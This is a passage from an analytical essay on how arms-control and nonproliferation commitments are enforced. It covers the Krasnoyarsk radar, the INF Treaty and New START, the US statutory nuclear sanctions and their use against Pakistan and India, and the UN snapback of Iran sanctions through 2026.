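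According to Koch and colleagues, none of these measures was tailored to the radar. Reagan responded mainly by continuing weapons programmes he already wanted, including the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his planned defence against ballistic missiles. He also promised that, unless the threat changed significantly, the United States would not deploy more long-range launchers or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union. The response was therefore believable, but it did little to punish the violation.

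Moscow announced in December 1986 that it would keep to the SALT II limits for the time being. It also kept the radar, which violated the ABM Treaty. It offered to stop building the radar if the United States stopped work on radars in Greenland and Britain, or to remove the equipment if Washington promised to stay in the treaty. In September 1988 Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international centre for peaceful space research. The Americans rejected all these offers, and a year later he agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze called the radar a "clear violation", and demolition followed.

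Some U.S. officials credit American firmness for Moscow's agreement to dismantle the radar. In New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official under President Trump, cites Washington's warning that there would be no new agreement on long-range or space weapons until Moscow corrected the violation. The Reagan administration had already weakened a similar threat. In March 1987 it called compliance an essential prerequisite for future agreements, but nine months later it signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It still kept the condition for START, the planned treaty on long-range weapons, and President Bush relaxed it only in 1990, after Moscow had agreed to dismantle the radar.

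Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West must also have mattered, and Koch and colleagues think an older style of Soviet government might have held out longer. But that wish cannot be the whole explanation, since he had defended the radar for four years. The radar was also of some value to him. The CIA judged in 1986 that it would close the last gap in the Soviet network for detecting and tracking missiles.

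Another explanation is that Moscow wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty, which stood in the way of SDI. In May 1988 Reagan told Gorbachev that he could not promise to stay in the treaty until the Soviet Union corrected its violations. The radar therefore gave the Americans a reason to leave a treaty that the Soviet Union needed.

This explanation is compatible with Ford's, and together they explain the timing better than the SALT II decision does. Moscow gave way more than three years after that decision, when keeping the radar was blocking agreements it wanted. Matching the violation probably contributed little. The ability to refuse to sign those agreements gave the Americans more influence.

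### The missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It resulted partly from a promise NATO made in 1979 to match the Soviet SS-20 missiles, which were legal, by stationing new American missiles in Europe from 1983 unless negotiations with Moscow made them unnecessary. The Soviet delegation walked out when the American missiles arrived but returned in 1985, and the treaty eventually removed four Soviet warheads from deployment for every American one. Thomas Moore, a former Republican Senate aide, gives that ratio in War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* and gives Reagan's deployments much of the credit. Matching can evidently help to produce a treaty when it creates weapons that the other side will make concessions to remove.

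In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. The United States had made no promise about how it would respond. Some Americans, including John Bolton, later Trump's national security adviser, wanted to develop forbidden missiles in return or leave the treaty. Others proposed targeting New START in retaliation.

Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, argued that leaving the treaty would do Moscow "a big favor". Russia had complained for a decade that the treaty denied it missiles it needed, while the United States already had similar missiles on ships and aircraft. He proposed that Washington give Russia about six months to correct the violation and announce that, if it did not, the United States would test in an allied Eastern European country a new radar system for tracking cruise missiles. If Russia deployed the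 prohibited missile, the United States could keep the system there permanently and add more interceptors.

This would have left the treaty in place, but it depended on unproven radars carried by tethered airships. In October 2015 one of the airships broke loose in Maryland and drifted into Pennsylvania, trailing its cable through power lines, and the programme did not recover. A violator can discount a threatened response if the equipment it requires does not yet work.

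Moore took a harder line, though he too opposed cancelling the treaty at that point, because only the side with a banned missile would benefit. He insisted on a prompt response that would deny Russia any gain. He also doubted that Krasnoyarsk was an encouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union had wanted the ABM Treaty, while it was unclear whether Russia wanted the INF Treaty. The evidence was also a problem, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001 and the American intelligence was too sensitive to publish.

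The Obama administration stayed in the INF Treaty and pressed Russia to comply. By 2017 American officials were saying that Russia had deployed the prohibited missile, the 9M729. Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, and on 4 December his Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Pompeo had specified the trigger, the response and the date, and the threat was credible because John Bolton, the national security adviser, and others in the administration wanted to leave anyway.

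The US threat to leave the INF Treaty gave Russia little reason to comply. Trump had also complained that the treaty left China free to build the missiles it banned, so Moscow could reasonably doubt that destroying its own would keep the United States in. Russia denied the violation and displayed what it said was the missile's container. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia immediately suspended its own obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

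The United States tested a previously banned missile 16 days after leaving the INF Treaty. Defense One's *What Happens After the INF Treaty?*, by one of the treaty's negotiators, reports that President Putin promised to match any American deployment and that American allies in Europe and Asia were reluctant to accept new missiles on their territory. The United States could now legally match Russia's missiles but had nowhere to put its own, while Russia's 9M729 was already in service. For that reason, NATO governments rejected Putin's pledge that Russia would not be the first to station such missiles in any region. Russia dropped the pledge in August 2025, citing American deployments.

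### New START

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) quotes a bipartisan American commission's finding that Russia had violated, or failed to comply with, nearly every major arms-control agreement with the United States over 20 years. New START, which lasted longer than most, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. The United States declared this a violation in January 2023. The following month Putin suspended Russia's participation, though his government said it would keep to the numerical limits.

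Washington then matched the violation in stages. In March 2023 it stopped giving Russia its twice-yearly data on American forces, and in June it stopped reporting movements of missiles and launchers and refused Russian inspections. American officials said they would reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance. The measures were lawful and proportionate and placed almost no burden on the United States, so there was no reason to doubt that it would carry them out.

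Matching Russia's violations did not bring it back into compliance. Acton had pointed out in 2014 that inspections and data exchanges were worth more to the United States than to Russia, because Russian analysts could learn a good deal about American forces from the newspapers. An equal loss of information therefore hurt Russia less. The United States could have matched more harshly by exceeding the warhead limit, but that would have freed Russia to do the same, and Russia was developing a missile that could carry many warheads at relatively low cost.

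Matching of this kind also weakens the agreement it is supposed to protect. After June 2023 the two countries exchanged little information under New START, so each had less to lose when it ended. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the two governments reached no agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

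## Sanctions made automatic by national law

The United States Congress has required penalties for nuclear proliferation since 1976. A president finds such a penalty harder to drop than a threat he made himself.

### The statutes

Congress began passing these sanctions laws after India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Many in Washington concluded that trade in civilian nuclear technology could spread weapons and that the NPT could not prevent this on its own. Senator Stuart Symington sponsored the first law, an amendment to the rules on foreign aid. Senator John Glenn wrote the second and later the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act of 1994. Another law, named after Senator Larry Pressler, applied only to Pakistan.

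Under all of them, the president determines whether the trigger has occurred.

| Law | Trigger | Penalty | Waiver | Treaty violation needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symington, 1976 | A country supplies or receives equipment or technology for enriching uranium, without full international safeguards | End of economic and military aid | Yes, if ending aid would seriously harm vital US interests and the country gives assurances that it will not build weapons | No |
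| Glenn, 1977 | A country supplies or receives technology for extracting plutonium, or a non-nuclear-weapon state explodes a device | End of economic and military aid | Yes for plutonium technology, none for an explosion under present law | No |
| Pressler, 1985 | The president cannot certify that Pakistan has no nuclear device | End of aid and arms sales to Pakistan | None | No |
| 1994 Act, on bombs and their parts | A non-nuclear-weapon state explodes or receives a device, or obtains parts or designs for one | Adds bans on arms exports, government credit, US bank loans to the government and some high-technology exports, and US opposition to international loans | None for a device, yes for parts and designs | No |
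| 1994 Act, on broken commitments | A country materially breaches a non-proliferation commitment to the United States | End of government arms sales | None | Yes |

The harshest penalties in the 1994 Act were added late. Rydell (1999), who helped Glenn draft the Act, reports in *Giving Nonproliferation Norms Teeth* that Glenn's original 1991 bill contained no new penalties for nuclear tests. When the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked whether the existing penalties should be tougher, Glenn replied that the law already covered the matter reasonably well. Two other senators, a Democrat and a Republican, then proposed much heavier sanctions, and the committee approved them 17 to 0. The full Senate passed the bill four times, each time by unanimous voice vote.

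Several other provisions apply to broken agreements. A country that violates its safeguards agreement, which lets international inspectors check that it is not diverting nuclear material to weapons, can lose American aid, nuclear exports and export credit. But the penalties for an explosion apply to any state that had not tested before 1967, the NPT's cutoff, whether or not it ever joined the treaty. In *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Highsmith (2023) notes that a state could incur American penalties just by leaving the NPT and ending inspections, even if it never built a weapon.

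Highsmith writes that a president who has reliable information about a triggering act must make a determination and cannot decline to apply the law. But the president still has to judge which information is reliable, so he can remain officially unsure about a secret programme for years.

### The states that never started

These sanctions have mostly failed once the United States has imposed them. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Nicholas Miller examined 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a nuclear weapons programme already under way. Only three (14 percent) succeeded, according to *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a published debate about the book. The failures included South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

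In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argued that this record leaves out the main effect of American sanctions, which is that the threat of them has deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s. Sanctions have not, he found, stopped programmes already under way. He expected the threat to work only when the state depended heavily on the United States for trade, aid or military protection and the threat was credible, and he credited Congress with making it credible.

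Miller tested this with a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. If he is right, dependence on the United States should have made a state less likely to seek nuclear weapons after 1976, when he says Congress made the threat of sanctions credible. The results supported this. He found that since the late 1970s only inward-looking governments with little to lose from American sanctions had pursued nuclear weapons. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades that followed.

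The low success rate of imposed sanctions is then a selection effect, meaning that the cases researchers can observe differ systematically from those they can't. Suppose ten states would each gain 10 units from having a nuclear weapon. Six depend on the United States and would each lose 15 units under sanctions, while the other four have few American ties and would each lose 4. If all ten expect sanctions, the six never start. The other four go ahead and continue under sanctions because they had already allowed for the loss. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions finds four failures in four attempts, although the threat kept six of the ten states from seeking a weapon.

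If one of the six dependent states does not believe the threat, it may start a programme, suffer the sanctions and give up. The researcher would then find one success in five attempts. Miller explains South Korea and Taiwan this way, since both began their programmes before Congress passed the laws and did not expect punishment. Sanctions can also succeed if they are heavier than the target expected, which he thinks helps explain why Iraq, and for a time Iran, gave way once many countries had joined the sanctions.

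The evidence for Miller's argument is the comparison between more and less dependent states, before and after 1976. A low success rate is compatible with the argument but does not support it, because a researcher would find the same four failures if the six dependent states had never wanted a weapon.

### Pakistan's yearly certificate

Pakistan began its weapons programme in the early 1970s, before any of these laws existed. In April 1979 President Carter cut off most American aid under the Symington amendment, because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. Congress made an exception in 1981 that allowed a six-year aid package worth $3.2 billion. Rydell counts five presidential waivers for Pakistan between 1982 and 1990.

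Under the Pressler amendment of 1985, aid to Pakistan would stop by default unless the president certified in writing each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Congress chose this wording over a stricter draft, which would also have required him to certify that Pakistan was not developing a device. Pakistan could therefore make all the parts of a bomb and keep its aid as long as Washington accepted that unassembled parts were not a device. Pakistani officials drew this distinction, which is one reason Glenn later wanted a law that covered components.

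Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush signed the certificate every year until 1989. Bush did not sign it in October 1990, and Pakistan lost more than $500 million a year in aid and did not receive 28 F-16 fighters it had ordered. By then, American intelligence had found stronger evidence of finished weapons. Washington also needed Pakistan much less because Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. Either change might have been enough to stop the certificates.

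By 1990 the penalty was too late to prevent Pakistan from building a weapon, and eight years of sanctions did not persuade it to give the weapon up. The episode weakens the claim that a statute is enough to make a threat credible. Congress legislated exceptions just as it had legislated the penalties, and the president accepted a narrow reading of the trigger because applying the law would have damaged a war effort he cared about more. The episode does not refute Miller, whose theory requires a credible threat, because Pakistan had good reason to doubt this one.

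### The tests of 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. President Clinton imposed the sanctions on 13 May because the law gave him no power to waive them. He tried to persuade Pakistan not to test, but it did so on 28 and 30 May and incurred the same sanctions. Pakistan, which was short of foreign currency and relied on international loans, suffered considerably more from them than India.

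Congress soon began to relax the sanctions. Senators had voted unanimously for the penalties without knowing which countries would face them, and the countries that did in 1998 were customers of American farmers. In July Congress exempted credit for food exports, shortly before Pakistan was due to buy a large amount of American wheat. In October it gave the president power to waive most of the sanctions for a year, and Clinton used it within weeks. President George W. Bush lifted nearly all the remaining ones in September 2001, when the United States again wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

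In 1998 it was practically certain that a nuclear test would be detected and that sanctions would begin, yet India and Pakistan both tested. One possible reason is that U.S. law made the start of the sanctions automatic but could not guarantee how long they would last. If a test is worth 10 units to a government and sanctions take away 4 a year, they must last more than two and a half years to outweigh the gain. A government that expects Congress to lift them sooner may test even if it is sure they will begin on time.

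India's earlier behaviour suggests that the law had some effect. In December 1995 American satellites detected preparations for a nuclear test. Washington protested, and the government of P. V. Narasimha Rao did not go ahead, probably in part because of the prospect of sanctions. The government that tested in 1998 had taken office two months earlier and had promised voters a more assertive nuclear policy, so it may have valued a test more highly than Rao's had.

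Rydell reports that critics of the 1994 Act called it a failure because it had not prevented the tests. Miller's reasoning applies to this criticism too, because India and Pakistan were the states least likely to respond to the threat. Both had built their weapons years before. Since then, only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon for the first time, and it had little American trade or aid to lose. That is weak evidence that the law works, because few other states had a weapon to test. Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, considers the wider international reaction to the 1998 tests so weak that it damaged the effort to prevent proliferation (*Averting Catastrophe*, 2007).

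### Whether the laws made the difference

Most participants in the 2019 debate accepted that the threat of American sanctions had deterred some states. They were less sure how much of that deterrence was due to the laws, because several other things changed at about the same time.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann suggested that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 might partly reflect the effect of the NPT, which came into force in 1970. In the exchange published by Saunders and colleagues, Miller replied that dependence on the United States reduced the odds of seeking nuclear weapons even when his model controlled for NPT ratification, which also reduced them. He pointed out that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976. This suggests that the treaty was not enough by itself, but six years is a short period, and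 Miller conceded that the treaty's effect is difficult to measure.

Countries that exported nuclear technology also began to coordinate their controls in the mid-1970s, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Julia Macdonald, another participant, thought the effect of these controls was difficult to separate from that of sanctions. Miller answered that no country firmly aligned with the United States had started a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1970s, while several other countries had. This is a good reply because a general shortage of equipment should have hindered both groups. American protection may have reduced the allies' desire for nuclear weapons, but many of them already had that protection before 1976.

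Macdonald also objected that Miller judged a threat's credibility mainly by whether the target gave in. Taiwan, for example, may have believed the American threat and continued anyway because it expected the United States to abandon it in any case or thought it could hide the work. Miller agreed that he needed more evidence of what these governments believed, and said few of the relevant documents were open to researchers.

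The historian Jayita Sarkar was more doubtful. She listed occasions when Washington made exceptions, including Carter's waivers to ship nuclear fuel to India after Congress had tightened the law in 1978. She argued that relative economic decline in the 1970s had left the United States with less power to hurt its allies, and that the laws mostly satisfied critics in Congress. Miller agreed that enforcement had been uneven but pointed to changes in behaviour. Before 1980, European allies exported enrichment or plutonium technology to seven countries, including Pakistan and Iraq. He found no clear case of a European government doing so afterwards.

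Andrew Coe accepted that sanctions had worked but wanted more attention to rewards, which he regarded as their mirror image. He thought Pakistan expected American aid whether or not it stopped its programme, so the aid gave it no reason to stop. Miller said that he had never dismissed rewards, and that a stronger formal alliance might have changed Pakistan's decision.

The timing suggests that South Korea responded to general American pressure more than to the statutes. It gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in January 1976, five months before the Symington amendment became law. American officials had warned that the purchase would endanger the wider relationship, and that was enough for a country that relied on American troops. In Miller's account, the United States also began imposing sanctions regularly in the late 1970s, at about the same time as Congress began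 requiring them. His data are therefore much stronger evidence that dependent states feared American punishment than that they feared it because it was automatic. The best argument for the statutes is that they outlast presidents who dislike them. Nixon took little interest in proliferation until India's test, and a law would have given him less room to ignore it.

### Declining leverage

If the threat works because other countries depend on the United States, it should weaken as they find alternatives. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue in *The End of Inhibition?* that this is already happening. By their figures, the American share of world output, adjusted for prices, fell from 20 percent in 1990 to 16 percent in 2021, while China's rose from 3.2 to 19 percent. Of the 33 nuclear reactors that foreign suppliers had begun building since 2000, China and Russia supplied 19 and the United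 States four. In 2014 Vietnam gave the United States only a non-binding statement that it would not enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell it reactors on easier terms. Iran sold more oil to China in 2022, under American sanctions, than in 2017 without them.

In the example with ten states, the six dependent ones hold back because they would lose 15 units under sanctions. If Chinese trade and loans reduced that loss to 8, all six would start, even though the law and the certainty of punishment had not changed. National shares of world output are only a rough guide to this loss. South Korea trades most with China, but no other country could replace the American forces that defend it.

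Anderson and colleagues also blame political polarisation in the United States, because other governments doubt that one president will honour the promises of the last. Miller made a related criticism in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). He wrote that in the 1970s Congress had largely solved the problem of making the threat of sanctions believable, and that the difficulty now lay in what Pauly calls coercive assurance, the promise to spare states that comply. Miller suggested giving Congress a chance to vote down a nuclear bargain at the outset, so that members who let it pass would be less likely to undermine it later.

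### Friends who want the bomb

Since 1998, the United States has not had to sanction a partner government for seeking nuclear weapons. The possibility became less remote when South Koreans began openly discussing whether to build nuclear weapons. In April 2023, Washington agreed to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear matters, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not acquire them. Anderson and colleagues describe this as the United States having to offer more for the same restraint.

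None of the general statutes exempts allies, but Highsmith finds that the consequences would depend heavily on what the ally did. If it left the NPT or secretly began making a weapon, the president would have to stop government arms sales to it and could not waive the ban, though American companies could still sell it arms under licence. He could waive the loss of foreign aid, export credit and nuclear cooperation. If the ally tested a weapon, it would face the full penalties of 1998, which some have called a "death sentence", and only a new law could lift them.

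An ally therefore has a strong reason to build a weapon without testing it, as Israel is widely believed to have done. The president could then waive most of the penalties, and probably would if he thought the alliance mattered more than the breach. A South Korean test would force him to stop selling arms to a country where the United States keeps about 28,500 troops, and he would have good reason to ask Congress for relief. Congress granted relief to India and Pakistan within months of their tests. If South Korea expected the same treatment, the law would deter it less than the wording suggests. But South Korea would still go without American credit and arms until Congress voted, and could lose the imported fuel for reactors that supply nearly a third of its electricity.

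## Sanctions that return unless the Security Council votes: Iran

Under American law, sanctions can start without a new vote in Congress. UN sanctions normally need a Security Council resolution, which requires nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). When those five and Germany agreed with Iran in July 2015 to limit Iran's nuclear programme, the Western governments wanted to lift the UN sanctions without letting Russia or China prevent their return. The negotiators therefore agreed that if a party complained about a breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them off.

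### How snapback works

Under the agreement, Iran cut its centrifuges by about two-thirds and gave up 98 percent of its enriched uranium, in return for relief from nuclear sanctions. The Security Council endorsed it unanimously on 20 July 2015 in Resolution 2231, whose text is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The procedure for bringing back the old sanctions, known as snapback, has four steps:

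1. A state that takes part in the agreement notifies the Council of an issue that it believes to be "significant non-performance" of another party's commitments.
2. Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within 10 days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notice.
4. If the Council does not adopt the draft, six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

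The complaining state can stop the process during those 30 days by telling the Council that the parties have resolved the issue. Otherwise, a permanent member that wants the sanctions back only has to veto the draft. Germany has no veto, so it would need a permanent member to veto the draft or the draft to get fewer than nine votes. In Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025), Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains that some of the six powers feared that a permanent member might veto an ordinary resolution to restore sanctions if Iran broke the agreement.

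Iran knew exactly which penalties would return, including an arms embargo, restrictions on missile technology and a binding demand to stop all uranium enrichment. It was less clear what would trigger them, because nobody had defined "significant non-performance". The penalties would return almost automatically once a government gave notice of a breach, but no government was obliged to give notice.

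Iran also warned that it would treat any return of the sanctions, "in whole or in part", as grounds to stop performing its commitments, and the Council noted this in paragraph 13 of the resolution. Unless the sanctions had already returned, the resolution would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement formally took effect, and the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue.

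### The promise to North Korea

Two years later the Council made an ordinary threat. In November 2017 North Korea tested a missile that could probably reach most of the United States, and on 22 December the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2397, which limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year. The Council also declared that it would further restrict oil exports to North Korea after another nuclear test or intercontinental missile launch.

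| | Resolution 2231, Iran | Resolution 2397, North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A participant reports significant non-performance | Another nuclear test or intercontinental missile launch |
| Response | Six earlier resolutions apply again | Further limits on oil, with no amount stated |
| Purpose of the vote | To stop the response | To begin it |
| Effect of a single veto | The sanctions return | Nothing changes |
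| Deadline | 30 days | None |

North Korea launched an intercontinental missile in March 2022. The United States proposed lowering the limits on refined petroleum to 375,000 barrels and on crude oil from 4 million barrels to 3 million. On 26 May, 13 members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft resolution, arguing that more sanctions would not help and that the United States should offer talks and some relief.

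Both had voted for the promise in 2017, and breaking it seems to have done them little harm. The trigger was far clearer than Iran's, so the failure was not caused by doubt about whether North Korea had met it. An automatic oil cut might still not have deterred the launch. North Korea had gone more than four years without a full intercontinental test, but it had announced a pause in 2018 while it negotiated with the United States, and those talks explain its restraint at least as well as the threat does.

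### Breaches without a response

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran agreement in May 2018, although Iran was complying, and restored American sanctions. The sanctions also applied to foreign companies and ended nearly all the trade the agreement had permitted. A year later, Iran announced that it would stop observing some of the agreement's limits.

The American sanctions had also reduced the damage that snapback could do. In the earlier model, a penalty of 15 units deters a violation worth 10 if the combined chance of detection and response is above 0.4. Suppose American sanctions already imposed 12 of those 15 units whatever Iran did. Restoring UN sanctions could then add only 3, which would raise the required chance to 0.77. Iran announced many of its breaches and inspectors reported them, so detection was close to certain and deterrence depended on whether Britain,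 France and Germany would respond.

The three European governments had good reasons not to use snapback. Iran's early breaches were modest, but snapback would have restored every sanction at once. In February 2020, for example, Iran held 132.7 tonnes of heavy water, against a limit of 130. If sanctions had returned, Iran would have abandoned its remaining commitments, including the extra inspections that the Europeans valued. The three governments instead began the agreement's dispute procedure on 14 January 2020 and agreed with the other parties to extend its timetable.

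The United States tried to use snapback in the summer of 2020. A UN arms embargo on Iran was due to expire in October, and the Council had just rejected an American proposal to extend it. On 20 August Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of Iran's breaches. He argued that the United States was still a participant in the nuclear agreement because paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 listed it by name. Thirteen of the fifteen members disagreed, since Trump had publicly left the agreement two years before. The Council's president took no action. The United States announced in September that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government treated them as in force. The Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

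Sanctions meant to return by default can therefore fail to return if the other Council members deny that a state entitled to start the process has done so. Davenport's statement that snapback "cannot be blocked" is correct only once those members accept the notice.

Negotiations to revive the agreement failed in 2022, when, according to the three European foreign ministers, Iran twice rejected workable texts. Their account of the breaches appears in Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward's *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), which transmitted the European notice to the Council. They also reported that Iran's total stock of enriched uranium had grown from about 372 kilograms in November 2019 to more than 8,400 in May 2025. By then, Iran was the only country without nuclear weapons that was producing uranium enriched to 60 percent.

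The threat of snapback did not deter these breaches. It may have helped keep Iran broadly within the limits for more than three years beforehand, but Iran had other reasons to comply. For most of that time compliance brought sanctions relief, and in the last year Iran was waiting to see whether Europe could make up for the American withdrawal. After 2019 the threat may still have discouraged more serious steps, such as enriching to 90 percent or leaving the NPT, but fear of an American or Israeli attack would explain that restraint equally well.

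### Thirty days in 2025

On 12 June 2025 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, before the sanctions that the Council had arranged ten years earlier were reimposed. On 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear site at Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation.

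By then the Europeans had much less reason to delay snapback. Iran had already abandoned most of the commitments it had threatened to abandon, so they had little more to lose if it carried out the rest of its threat. Waiting had also become dangerous. Each government could reasonably delay while its right to trigger snapback had years left to run, but that right would now expire in October. Davenport thought the Council would be unlikely to impose new pressure afterwards unless Iran clearly moved to build a weapon.

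In July the three governments offered to extend the mechanism temporarily if Iran resumed talks with Washington, met its safeguards obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Iran did not accept, and they sent their notice on 28 August. They could have waited almost three more weeks and still finished the process before the resolution expired, but Russia would hold the Council's presidency in October. Also on 28 August, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), Russia and China put forward a draft that would have extended the resolution until 18 April 2026.

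The deadline produced one concession, an arrangement for restarting inspections that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on 9 September. Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, reports that Grossi said it gave a clear understanding of inspection procedures, while Araghchi said the parties would still have to discuss what access inspectors would get. The Europeans found the arrangement insufficient because it set no dates for visiting the bombed sites.

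Iran wanted assurances that nobody would attack it during negotiations, which the Europeans could not provide. They could bring back UN sanctions, but most of what Iran hoped to gain by avoiding the sanctions depended on Washington. Araghchi later said that Iran and France had made progress on a compromise but that France could not get American approval. The Europeans said that Iran had not engaged seriously.

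On 19 September the Council voted on keeping the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained. The draft was five votes short of passing, so the Europeans did not need the veto that the negotiators had designed the mechanism around. A week later, the Russian and Chinese proposal for an extension also got only four votes. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, the evening of 27 September in New York.

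The Europeans carried out the threat more than six years after the first breaches. If a government discounts future results by 10 percent a year, a penalty of 3 units that arrives six years later counts as only 1.6 units when the government decides whether to cheat.

President Masoud Pezeshkian called the return of the sanctions unfair and illegal but said Iran would remain in the NPT. His government said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement. This was milder than Iran's threatened withdrawal from the treaty, but it closed the most promising route back to inspections.

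### Whether the sanctions legally returned

Iran, Russia and China deny that any sanctions returned. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France's unlawful actions* (2025) appeared the day after the notice. The three countries' foreign ministers then jointly challenged the notice in a letter, which Iran Watch's *Iran-China-Russia Joint Letter to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) dates to 2 September.

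Their first objection is that the Europeans had no right to complain because they had broken the agreement themselves. In a letter held by the IAEA, Iran accuses them of "chronic non-compliance". European companies had left Iran to avoid American penalties, and in October 2023 the European governments kept missile-related sanctions that the agreement had scheduled for removal. Russia made a similar argument against the United States in 2020, citing a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice that a party which does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship.

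The Europeans answer that they consistently kept their commitments. They are in a better position than the United States was in 2020, because they never left the agreement and paragraph 11 requires only that a participant believe another has failed to keep its commitments. Neither fact settles whether a participant can lose its right to complain through its own breaches. Iran's argument that it can is respectable, but it would let almost any violator escape sanctions by pointing to a smaller failure on the other side.

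Russia and China also deny that the Europeans properly began the agreement's dispute procedure, which was supposed to come before a complaint to the Council. The Europeans point out that they invoked it in writing on 14 January 2020 and the agreement's coordinator, Josep Borrell, publicly acknowledged this the same day. Ministers and officials then discussed the breaches at several meetings. In any case, the Council had only encouraged the parties to use the procedure and had not made completing it a condition of snapback.

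Iran's remaining argument is that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that every restriction ended with it. According to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026), Iran repeated this in a letter of 2 December 2026 and said that the Secretary-General no longer had any mandate to report on the resolution. The European reply, in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025), is that paragraph 12 cancelled the paragraph containing the expiry date when the sanctions returned on 28 September, so the resolution did not expire three weeks later.

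The text supports the Europeans here, because paragraph 9 says the termination would not occur if the old sanctions had already been reapplied. Whether the sanctions came back and continued past October therefore depends on whether the notice was valid, and no court has ruled on that. The UN Secretariat acted on the European reading, telling all member states that the sanctions applied and putting the lists of sanctioned people and companies back online.

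### War and the June memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that the first strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and that the war again damaged nuclear facilities. A ceasefire paused the fighting in April. On 14 June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding that opened 60 days of negotiations.

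Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) reported doubts about whether Iran could receive the economic relief it wanted, because the Security Council was divided. An American president can relax many American sanctions, but removing UN sanctions requires a new Security Council resolution. After September 2025 the normal voting rule applied again, so any permanent member could veto the removal of the sanctions, just as it could once have vetoed their suspension. Voting to lift the sanctions was also difficult for Russia and China because it would imply that the sanctions existed.

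The memorandum collapsed over a different issue. According to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), the two sides disagreed about control of the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. By late August, Trump had lost interest in reviving the deal on its original terms and preferred economic pressure. The United States blockaded Iranian ports, while Iran demanded that ships use a route it had designated through the strait.

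### Sanctions without monitors

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations, the board's first such referral in 20 years. Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC* gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

The next day the Council voted 11 to 2 to put the issue on its agenda. Russia and China opposed this but could not block it, because no member can veto a procedural vote. Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, reported that the two governments were blocking the committee that supervises the sanctions, whose legitimacy they reject. The committee decides by consensus, so either government could stop its work.

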